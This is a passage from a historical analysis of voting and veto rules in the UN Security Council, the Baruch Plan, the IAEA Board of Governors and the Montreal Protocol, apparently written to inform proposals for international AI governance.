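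The Charter's amendment rule, Article 108, protected this arrangement from later change. All five permanent members must ratify any amendment, so each can block a proposal to reduce its veto.

### San Francisco and the Australian amendment

Fifty governments met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to negotiate the UN Charter. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) describes their debate over whether the veto should exist, how far it should extend, and which states should have it. Many smaller states wanted a narrower veto and a stronger General Assembly. Their most persistent advocate was H. V. Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs.

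Evatt was willing to leave the great powers a veto over the use of force, but objected to their veto over conciliation. Forde and Evatt (1945) argued in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* that one great power with no part in a dispute could block a peaceful settlement that the ten other Council members and both parties wanted. Australia also proposed that no single power should be able to block a Charter amendment if the Assembly had approved it twice by a two-thirds majority, with three permanent members in favour each time (Department of External Affairs, 1945).

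In committee on 17 May, fourteen states, including Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Belgium, strongly supported Australia's position on conciliation. The four sponsoring powers (Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States) and five other states opposed it. France and South Africa said they would support the Yalta formula for the sake of unity among the great powers, whatever its merits. A subcommittee then sent the sponsors 22 questions about what the formula meant.

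The sponsors could not answer at once because they disagreed. The Soviet delegation held that a permanent member could veto the discussion of a dispute. *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records an argument about this on 4 June. Gromyko said that the first discussion could be the most important link in a chain of events leading to enforcement, and even to war. Leo Pasvolsky, an American official, asked how a member could refuse to discuss a situation before knowing what it was. The Soviet lawyer Sergei Golunsky noticed an oddity in the American position. The Americans agreed that one permanent member could veto a motion to end a discussion, so a single power could keep a discussion going but not prevent it from starting.

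Roosevelt's former aide Harry Hopkins raised the question with Stalin in Moscow, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a veto over discussion. The Spectator (1945) observed that the smaller states had thought nothing worth having would be left if one power could veto discussion. The permanent members kept their veto over decisions to investigate. On 7 June the sponsors set out these terms in a joint statement, which France endorsed. They adopted much of Gromyko's reasoning about chains of events, but applied it only from the investigation onwards.

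The newspaper report *San Francisco Talks* says that at least two of the five great-power delegations were also spreading word that Russia would not ratify the Charter if the small nations succeeded in amending the veto. In *Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt (1945) told Australia's acting prime minister that most countries would yield "under great pressure" and hope for improvement later. Minutes published by the U.S. State Department show Stettinius, by then Secretary of State, planning on 8 June to discuss how to "handle" Evatt and what to do about the Latin American delegations.

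The committee rejected the Australian amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five states absent. In his cable of 13 June 1945, also headed *Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt called the result "remarkable evidence" that the conference broadly agreed with Australia, because Belgium, Canada, India and others had abstained after supporting its general position. His reading is generous, given that only ten of the fifty states voted for the amendment, but the May debate gives it some support.

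The abstainers could not have changed the result by themselves, because the amendment needed a two-thirds majority. If all fifteen had voted for it, it would have had 25 votes out of 45, five too few. If the five absent states had also voted for it, it would have had 30 out of 50, four too few. The twenty opponents were enough to block it, and some of them may have preferred the Australian text. In the General Assembly the following year, several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained because of pressure.

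### What smaller states received

Smaller states received six of the eleven Council seats, which the Assembly filled for two-year terms. The permanent members needed the votes of at least two of these six to pass anything, so any five of the six could together block a decision. The first six elected members were Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland, and four of them had voted for the Australian amendment.

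The smaller states also received a General Assembly in which each member has one vote. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, but Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it. The Assembly also controls the budget. Evatt's government regarded the gains in the Assembly and the new Economic and Social Council as substantial. However, the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* notes that the smaller states failed to win the Assembly the power to interpret the Charter.

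The promise of a review conference gave them less than it appeared to. Evatt wanted a conference on a fixed date in the fifth year. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945) show the five powers looking for what Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, called a "harmless compromise". They were willing to let two thirds of the Assembly call a conference, instead of three quarters, and most were also willing to put the question on the Assembly's agenda in the tenth year. Gromyko accepted the first concession on condition that all five powers would still have to ratify any changes, but he resisted the second because it would make the Charter look temporary.

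The smaller states got both in Article 109, which put the proposal for a conference on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth annual session and let a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members approve it. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference but set no date, and none has taken place. Each permanent member could still veto any changes such a conference proposed.

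### Procedure, abstention and absence

The Charter does not define "procedural matters", so the Council had to decide for itself which matters were procedural. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official survey of the Council's votes up to 1954, finds that members treated the agenda, adjournments and the conduct of business as procedural without objection. They disagreed about whether other matters, such as setting up a fact-finding body, were procedural.

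The sponsors' statement of June 1945 had allowed permanent members to veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. A permanent member could first vote against treating a question as procedural, which made it substantive, and then veto it. This became known as the double veto. In May 1948 the Council considered a proposal to set up a subcommittee on the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. Eight of the eleven members voted to treat the proposal as procedural, but the Soviet Union voted against, and the Council's French president ruled that the Soviet vote made it substantive. Six members voted to overrule him, one fewer than the seven needed.

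The double veto depended on the other permanent members' cooperation. In September 1950 China's seat still belonged to the Nationalist government in Taiwan, which tried to stop the Council from inviting the Communist government in Beijing to a debate. Nine members voted to treat the invitation as procedural and only China voted against, but the Council's British president ruled that the invitation was procedural. China challenged the ruling, and the president put the challenge to a vote. No member voted for or against it or abstained, and the president announced that the ruling stood. Members voted five times in these years on whether a question was procedural, and a permanent member's opposition decided the result in three of those votes.

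In April 1949 the Assembly tried to narrow the veto by recommending 35 kinds of decision that the Council should treat as procedural. Four of the five permanent members had sponsored the resolution. All five met that October but failed to agree because the Soviet Union would not change its position.

The treatment of abstention moved in the other direction, without an amendment. On a literal reading, a decision that needs "the concurring votes of the permanent members" fails if one of them abstains, but the Council never applied the words that way. Between 1946 and 1954 it adopted 64 apparently non-procedural decisions with at least one permanent member abstaining, and all five permanent members endorsed the practice. When the Council recommended Israel for UN membership in March 1949, nine members voted in favour, Egypt voted against and Britain abstained. Some elected members argued that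 the Council could not modify the Charter through practice, but none formally challenged the result. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971.

A permanent member of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a decision, so it doesn't have to choose between endorsing the decision and vetoing it. At the IMF, by contrast, abstaining from a special-majority vote has the same effect as voting no. The Council's practice probably also made it easier for members to later accept decisions the Council made while a permanent member was absent.

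### Korea and Uniting for Peace

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate began boycotting the Council because it would not give China's seat to the government in Beijing. North Korea invaded South Korea that June, and the Council recommended military help for the South. The Soviet Union denied that the Council could act without it. Its delegate returned in August and vetoed further resolutions, but the American-led force was already fighting, and he could not use the veto to withdraw it.

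With the Soviet Union back in its seat, the United States turned to the General Assembly, where it then had a dependable majority. In November 1950 the Assembly adopted Uniting for Peace by 52 votes to 5. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a threat to the peace at once if a lack of unanimity among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force where there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any seven members of the Council, or a majority of UN members, could call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member could veto the call.

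The Uniting for Peace resolution let the General Assembly take up matters that a veto had blocked in the Council, but the Assembly could only recommend action, so states were not bound as they are by Council decisions under Article 25. Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much depended on pressure from other states. Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its intervention in Hungary. The Assembly called for withdrawal in both cases at emergency sessions. Britain and France withdrew under heavy American financial pressure, and a UN force took their place. The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising because no state was prepared to force it to stop.

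Members outvoted in the Assembly could also refuse to pay. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN force in Egypt, and both it and France later refused to pay for the UN operation in the Congo. A recommendation that members had to pay for was close enough to a binding decision that powerful members resisted it as one. Under the Charter, a member two years behind with its contributions loses its Assembly vote. The United States pressed for this penalty, and the Assembly held almost no votes in its 1964–65 session to avoid a confrontation. The United States dropped the demand in August 1965.

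### From 11 members to 15

UN membership more than doubled between 1945 and 1963, mostly through decolonisation, while the Council kept its six elected seats. In December 1963 the Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats and raise the required majority from seven votes to nine. Among the permanent members, China voted in favour, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained.

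Article 108 lets permanent members block an amendment at ratification, but not when the Assembly adopts it. All five ratified, and the enlargement took effect on 31 August 1965. It remains the only change to the Council's size. France and the Soviet Union could have stopped it by not ratifying. They presumably judged that frustrating almost a hundred states would harm them more than adding four seats, which left their own vetoes untouched.

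The Banzhaf index, the measure of voting power applied earlier to the IMF, shows what the new members gained. Under the old rule, a successful group needed all five permanent members and at least two of the six elected ones, so there were 57 possible groups. Each permanent member was decisive in all 57, while each elected member was decisive only in the five that included exactly one other elected member. Under the new rule there are 848 successful groups, and each elected member is decisive in 84.

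| | Before 1965 | After 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected votes needed if all five permanent members agree | 2 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Elected members needed to block a decision | 5 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of voting power, each permanent member | 18.1 percent | 16.7 percent |
| Share of voting power, each elected member | 1.6 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Share of voting power, all elected members | 9.5 percent | 16.5 percent |

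The elected members gained power as a group, but each one has hardly more than before. The calculation counts an abstention as a vote against, but a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. So since the enlargement, nine of the ten elected members can pass a decision while all five permanent members abstain. Under the old rule, the six elected members always needed at least one permanent member's vote.

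*Voting and vetoing* (1996) uses a bargaining model and reaches a bleaker result, in which members without a veto receive none of the benefits of a decision in every equilibrium. Veto holders must satisfy one another, but they need the votes of only some other members and can choose those that ask for least. The paper examines adding members without a veto as a way to reduce this imbalance. The model covers only gains from the decision itself, but elected members may also value a seat for the prestige or information it brings.

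### Did the veto buy acceptance?

The United States Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. In March 1920 it had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League Covenant, when a vote of 49 to 35 in favor fell seven votes short of the required two thirds. The veto cannot by itself explain the different results, because the United States could have blocked most League Council decisions too.

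Other things had changed too. American critics had feared that Article 10 of the Covenant, which committed members to preserve one another's territory, would draw the country into wars whatever the Council decided. President Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace talks, whereas the American delegation at San Francisco included Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg. *United Nations Conference* notes that both were ranking members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A second world war had also discredited the policy of staying out.

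Roosevelt had said in 1944 that the veto should be narrowed, partly because senators and the public would not support letting a state vote in its own case. But after he met members of the Foreign Relations Committee in January 1945, a colleague reported that Roosevelt had gone further than expected towards the Soviet demand for unanimity, according to a diary record the U.S. State Department published. The Senate would probably have accepted a Charter with the Australian amendment, but it is much harder to imagine 89 senators voting for a Council that could order military action over American objections.

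The evidence that the veto was a condition of membership is better for the Soviet Union. From Dumbarton Oaks onwards, it refused to join on terms that would have let others act against it without its consent. It gave way at Yalta on voting in its own disputes, and in June 1945 on using the veto to block discussion, but never on enforcement. So it appears to have insisted only on the veto over enforcement and to have been willing to bargain over the rest. In 1946 it also rejected the United States' request, under the Baruch Plan, to give up the veto for atomic energy.

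The Soviet Union also stayed in the UN after the wartime alliance broke up. Roberts attributes this to the veto, which was meant to hold that alliance together. In June 1946 Stalin asked the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, what else the Americans and British expected if they used their majority to lord it over the Soviet Union. The Soviet government also learned from the 1950 boycott what the Council could do in its absence, which gave it another reason to keep attending.

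All fifty delegations at San Francisco approved the Charter, including those of the many smaller states that had criticised the veto. These states accepted it because the alternative seemed to be no organisation, or one without the Soviet Union, so their approval is weak evidence that they thought the veto legitimate. Within eighteen months Cuba asked the Assembly for a conference to revise the Charter. Recent efforts to restrain the veto, such as Assembly debates after each use, have still had to leave Article 27 unchanged.

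### Acting outside the Council

A veto can stop the Council from authorising an action, but it does not stop a strong state from acting anyway. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, uses game theory to model bargaining in the Council when a superpower can act alone or with an ally. The other veto holders then have to weigh a proposal against what the superpower would do without them, and may accept an agreement they would otherwise have vetoed.

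For example, suppose the possible responses to a crisis lie on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (the response the United States prefers). Russia prefers 2, and each state judges a result by its distance from what it prefers. If the only alternative is doing nothing, Russia will accept anything up to 4. Now suppose the United States can impose 10 alone, but with drawbacks it considers as bad as giving up four points. It then values acting alone as much as an agreement on 6, so both states prefer an agreement between 6 and 10 to unilateral action. If the United States could not act alone, Russia would veto all of these agreements.

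Voeten finds that the superpower usually still has to accept less than its ideal result. If another member, such as Russia, vetoes a proposal because it wrongly believes the threat to act alone is a bluff, the United States may carry out the threat, which leaves both worse off than an agreement would have. The Good Authority post *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies the argument to Syria, where American threats of air strikes preceded an agreement with Russia to remove the government's chemical weapons. In 1999, by contrast, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to authorise the bombing.

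The formal vote still matters in this account. Russia can obtain concessions only because the United States puts some value on the Council's approval, and only a veto holder can withhold that approval alone. Voeten's model has only one superpower, whereas there were two between 1945 and 1965. Each could make the other's unilateral action dangerous, so both had fewer attractive alternatives to a deadlocked Council.

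## Atomic energy control and the refusal to give up the veto, 1946–1957

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an exception to the veto it had wanted a year earlier. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as American delegate, presented the plan on 14 June to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. An international authority would control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, and no permanent member could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused. Ten years later it accepted an atomic agency whose board decides by majority, with no veto for any state. Few other cases come so close to testing how a powerful state acts when it has no veto to protect it.

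### Baruch's plan

A treaty that only banned the bomb would have been hard to police, because most of the steps that produce fuel for a reactor also produce material for a weapon. Baruch therefore proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise a secret weapons programme.

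Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous plant without a licence. The Security Council would decide on the punishment, which might mean war, and no member could veto it. He ruled out the veto mainly because there would be little time for debate. He thought a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

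Baruch himself added the penalties and the ban on vetoes. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, traces much of the rest to a State Department report of March 1946 by groups under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The groups thought international ownership would give warning, because if a government seized a plant, the other members would notice and could go to war before that government had enough bombs to threaten them. Both groups opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought the idea was politically unworkable at the time. Baruch thought a warning was not enough, and Truman sided with him.

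Baruch's plan also set an order of events, but no dates. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later Gromyko, now the Soviet representative on the Security Council, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention would have banned atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and a committee would work out methods of control and sanctions. Since only the United States had bombs, the convention could have disarmed it before any inspector started work. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported home that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported Baruch's approach at the same meeting.

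Gromyko opposed the American plan. He argued that punishment without the agreement of all five permanent members would undermine the Charter, and that an international owner of atomic plants would interfere in countries' internal affairs. In July he added that the proposed inspection was incompatible with sovereignty.

The Soviet position then shifted on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and Molotov from that autumn. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and he suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. On 30 December Gromyko told the Commission that such bodies should follow their own rules and take majority decisions "in appropriate cases", but he still insisted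 on the veto over sanctions. The Soviet Union had made a similar distinction at San Francisco, where it gave up the veto over discussion but kept it over enforcement.

### The vote and the deadlock

The Commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishment as the only major point of disagreement, but later events proved this too hopeful.

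The vote shows that giving up the veto would have been a much greater sacrifice for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Nine of the ten supporters sat on the Security Council, where seven votes could then pass a decision. Without vetoes, the United States could have lost two of these supporters and still had enough votes to punish the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union and Poland had only two of the five votes needed to block a decision. The United States also offered to give up its own veto over atomic sanctions, but it was unlikely to need one with this majority.

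The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent it back in March 1947. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, but the Commission did not accept them, and the Soviet Union voted against a second report that September. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted deadlock. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports, and the General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, soon after news of the first Soviet atomic explosion.

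In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad backing. The votes support this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that other states thought the plan fair. As Wu points out, a country without atomic weapons could either build its own at great expense or accept access on terms set by the only country that had them.

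### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet speeches focused heavily on the veto. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American diplomat whose later book Wu cites, thought Baruch's clause had given the Soviet Union "the wrong reason" to refuse, because it turned an argument about atomic control into one about the political basis of the UN. He also thought the United States should have explored the Soviet offer of majority decisions inside the control body. But restoring the veto would not have resolved other objections. Gromyko called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the 1947 amendments raised questions such as whether a ban on weapons should come first, in a separate treaty.

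The order of disarmament was a serious obstacle for both governments. Acheson wanted a trial phase to show whether other states would keep their word before the United States went further. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on Acheson's committee, feared that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior because of its large armies. The plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits and forgo its own bomb while the United States kept its bombs, with no date set for giving them up. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech.

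The two sides also disagreed about inspection, regardless of the voting rule. The Soviet Union offered periodic visits to plants that a government had declared, but it opposed stationing inspectors permanently and proposed almost nothing to deal with secret plants. The majority wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to every country's territory. The Soviet Union was a closed state that had recently suffered a devastating invasion, and it could see such access as a way for enemies to find targets and weaknesses.

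Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This is one participant's late recollection, but it fits the timing. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need ranged from 5 to 25 years, so American negotiators underrated how well it could do without an agreement. If Gromyko was right, no voting rule could have saved the plan. His explanation seems the most likely, although the disputes over inspection and the order of disarmament might have led even a Soviet government willing to do without the bomb to reject the plan.

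It is also doubtful that the United States would have ratified Baruch's clause. Baruch had promised senators that no agreement would be made without Congress's consent. In 1948 the Senate recommended removing the veto from decisions on peaceful settlement and the admission of members, but its Foreign Relations Committee said that all the great powers would vigorously oppose removing it from enforcement. These powers were still unwilling to have their troops "thrown into action without their consent".

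### A board without a veto

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that states did not use its help for military purposes. Bechhoefer and Stein, who both served as American advisers in the negotiations, describe them in *Atoms for Peace* (1957).

The negotiators considered weighting votes by contributions, as at the IMF, but found it too difficult to compare the value of different materials. They also considered permanent seats for the leading atomic powers, but could not find a lasting criterion. They settled on Board of Governors seats for the most technically advanced states, identified by description rather than by name. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (UK Treaty Series, 1958) gave the Board 23 members.

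| Seats on the original Board | Who qualified | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The members most advanced in atomic technology, then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada | The outgoing Board |
| 5 | The most advanced member in each region that those five did not cover | The outgoing Board |
| 2 | Two of four named uranium producers: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal | The outgoing Board |
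| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | The outgoing Board |
| 10 | Members from across the regions | The General Conference of all members |

Each governor has one vote. A simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, but the budget needs two thirds. With all 23 voting, twelve votes passed an ordinary decision, so the other members could outvote the five leading states even when those five agreed. Eight votes could block the budget, so the five needed three allies to do so. They were protected by their near-certain seats and by the outgoing Board's power to choose 13 of the next 23 members, a majority, although the Statute specified what kinds of state it had to choose.

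The leading states have no veto over amendments either. Two thirds of those voting in the General Conference must approve a change, and two thirds of all members must then accept it. An accepted change binds every member, but a member that objects may withdraw from the Agency. The five leading states also could not keep their group closed. The IAEA's *Statute* records amendments to the Board's composition in 1963 and 1973, and the version in the East German official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), reserves seats for the nine most advanced members instead of five.

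### Why other states accepted technical privilege

Eighty-two states met in New York in the autumn of 1956 to settle the Statute. They approved the article on the Board by 71 votes to 1, with three abstentions, but many wanted a different Board. An amendment from Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria, intended to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, failed in a 26–26 tie, with 18 abstentions. The American and Soviet delegates urged the conference to leave the formula alone. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, said his government disagreed with some of it but would accept a compromise in which all sides had given way.

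The critics received some concessions. The conference put a general review of the Statute on the agenda of the fifth annual session, much as the San Francisco conference had promised a review of the Charter. It also gave African, Asian and Latin American states all six elected seats on the commission that prepared the Agency's launch. During the negotiations the General Conference, where each member has one vote, had gained wider powers to discuss the Agency's work and make recommendations.

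Technical advancement was a relevant ground for privilege because the advanced states were expected to supply the material and knowledge for the work. Newcomers could also qualify, and applying the test region by region gave states in Asia, Africa and Latin America reserved seats on the same ground as the great powers. The five most advanced states included Canada, which had no veto in the Security Council, but not China, which had one. However, as Bechhoefer and Stein note, the five could keep their seats even if they contributed nothing to the Agency, which weakened the argument that privilege should follow usefulness.

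The Agency's limited powers probably mattered even more. A state that ratified the Statute became subject to inspection only if it accepted the Agency's help or asked it to inspect the state's own activities or an arrangement with other states. Bechhoefer and Stein expected the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada not to need this help for the foreseeable future. A hostile majority on the Board could therefore annoy these states, but it could not send inspectors into their weapons plants.

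The countries that expected to receive help had more reason to worry. The conference spent about half its debates on safeguards, the rules for checking how states used the Agency's help. India led the opposition to them, fearing that the Agency would gain permanent power over the economies of recipient countries. The compromise let states keep the plutonium their reactors produced if they could use it for research or as fuel, under continued inspection. They had to deposit any surplus with the Agency.

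### Where the veto returns

If inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, the Director General passes their report to the Board. The Board can find a violation by simple majority and must then call on the state to correct it. It also reports the violation to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off help and ask the state to return the materials it was given, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote.

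Any stronger measure is up to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto sanctions to protect itself or an ally, but it cannot veto the Board's finding. Gromyko had described a similar division in December 1946, when he accepted majority decisions on inspection but not on punishment.

| Question | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet proposals, 1946–47 | IAEA Statute, 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The Authority | States | States, mostly |
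| What can inspectors visit? | Any relevant site | Declared plants, periodically | Activities covered by an agreement |
| What happens to existing bombs? | The owner gives them up after controls work | The owner destroys them within three months | Nothing |
| Can a permanent member veto sanctions? | No | Yes | Yes, in the Security Council |

### How far one comparison goes

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA even though neither had a veto inside it, and their representatives defended its Board in almost the same terms. This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, which had at first opposed any agency that handled large quantities of atomic material unless states banned atomic weapons.

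We cannot conclude from this history that the ban on vetoes caused the Baruch Plan to fail. The United States never offered the same plan with the veto restored, which would have tested this directly. Much else also changed between 1946 and 1956: the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, Stalin died, and negotiators replaced international ownership of the atomic industry with inspection by agreement. Any of these changes could have made a board without a veto easier to accept.

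The IAEA's Board had no power to limit the most valuable weapons or technology of the leading nuclear states by majority vote, so the agency also does not show that a powerful state would obey such a vote. An AI body of the kind now proposed on the IAEA model would need this power to restrain the leading AI states, and the Soviet Union refused to accept it in 1946.

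## The double majority of the Montreal Protocol, 1987 to today

Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on an industry inside the most powerful states, a power the IAEA's Board never had. Governments concluded the protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and the cleaning of computer chips, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. A meeting of the parties, the states that have joined, can order every party to cut these chemicals faster. Such a decision, called an adjustment, needs no ratification, and no party can veto it.

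Only 24 countries signed the treaty at first, but it entered into force within 15 months. By 1999, 168 countries had ratified it, according to Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator (*Contrasting approaches*, 1999). Today every member of the United Nations belongs to it.

### How an adjustment becomes binding

Article 2(9) sets out the procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows the original voting formula beside the one that replaced it.

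1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs, as Article 6 requires.
2. The Secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The meeting makes every effort to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, the parties can vote as a last resort. A proposal needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, and it must also pass a second test, which changed in 1990.
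5. The depositary, the UN official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment binds every party, unless the decision itself sets another date.

The first adjustments followed this sequence closely. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations, and its *Note by the Executive Director* (1990) describes how four panels reported in 1989 and a working group combined their reports and drafted proposals. Proposals for the June 1990 meeting had to reach the Secretariat by 1 December 1989, but parties could still raise later ideas if they were close enough to something already circulated.

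A party that loses a vote has no right to opt out of the result. It can leave the Protocol, but only by giving a year's notice after four years under the first controls.

### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment can change the limits on a chemical that the Protocol already lists, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment. Amendments follow the rules of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a 1985 agreement on research and cooperation, and bind only the states that ratify them.

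The parties used both methods on the same day, 29 June 1990, at a meeting in London. The adjustments, which sped up the cuts in the original eight chemicals, took effect for all parties eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. It needed twenty ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and then only for the parties that had ratified it. By the end of July 1993, 65 parties had done so.

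Later adjustments to the controls on a chemical added by amendment bind only the parties that have accepted that amendment, so the treaty has different members for different chemicals. A speaker quoted in UNEP's *Report Of The Sixth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* warned in 1992 that each new amendment would create more categories of parties, and asked for a formula to prevent this.

The parties adopted the most recent amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) confirms that the parties used the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure. The HFC limits did not bind the United States until it ratified the amendment in 2022. The parties were still adopting decisions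 about the amendment's ratification at their annual meetings in 2025.

Binding adjustments are unusual in environmental law. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, collected 491 amendment procedures from 691 environmental agreements and found that most let every party veto a change. Where a majority can adopt a change, states that object can often opt out. Of the 20 chemicals that parties have added to the Stockholm Convention on long-lived pollutants, for example, Australia has accepted none, India eight and China eleven. Treaties with a few dominant members are less likely to have an amendment procedure, and those that have one tend to protect each state's consent more strongly. Bélanger and Morin infer that powerful states dislike agreements that others can change without their assent. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, at least for chemicals already on its lists.

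### Counting consumption, 1987

Under the original formula, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties, and those supporters had to represent at least half of all parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* explains that changing the last and largest step in the 1987 schedule, a 50 percent cut in CFCs, required supporters representing two thirds of that consumption.

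The Secretariat's handbook gives 1986 consumption for the countries that had joined and reported by the early 1990s.

| Reporting parties | Consumption in 1986, tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 712,646 | 66.3 percent |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 164,140 | 15.3 percent |
| Asia and the Pacific, including Japan | 145,980 | 13.6 percent |
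| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33,189 | 3.1 percent |
| Africa | 18,842 | 1.8 percent |

The Western countries in the first row could together block any adjustment, because the rest of the world had only about a third of the consumption. No single country had half of it, so none could block alone. All the other regions together could block a change to the 50 percent cut, because the Western countries' 66.3 percent was slightly less than two thirds. Developing countries accounted for about 6 percent of the parties' consumption, so the consumption test gave them almost no influence.

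This formula resembles the double majority of states and activity in the ten-state example. It protected the large consumers from the many small ones but not from one another. The United States accepted it, but a few days before the signing the American delegation had asked for stronger protection in the rule for bringing the treaty into force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* describes a proposal to keep the treaty from taking effect until every country with at least 10 percent of world CFC production had ratified it. That would have given the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, among others, a veto over its start. American officials said they wanted to keep competitors from staying outside the treaty while American companies obeyed it. The Soviet Union supported the idea. Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed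 it, and New Zealand's chief delegate, Tom Clarkson, compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch".

The United States did not get this veto. The final text required eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. This rule also gave large consumers weight as a group, without naming any of them or guaranteeing any one of them a veto.

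Other large producers had more to fear from later votes than the United States did. Benedick (2005) told the American Senate that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had adamantly opposed controls, led by the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union. A rule that counted only countries would have let states with little or no CFC industry impose faster cuts on these producers. Under the consumption test, the twelve EC countries needed only one or two large allies to block such cuts. That is probably why they could accept a binding vote, although this is an inference from the numbers, and no negotiator is on record as giving that reason.

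Few of the states that might have objected to the formula took part. Developing countries were "basically absent" in 1987, according to Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated the control measures, in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. The Americans had tried especially hard to involve South Korea, which was industrialising fast, but it did not come.

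### Counting two groups, 1990

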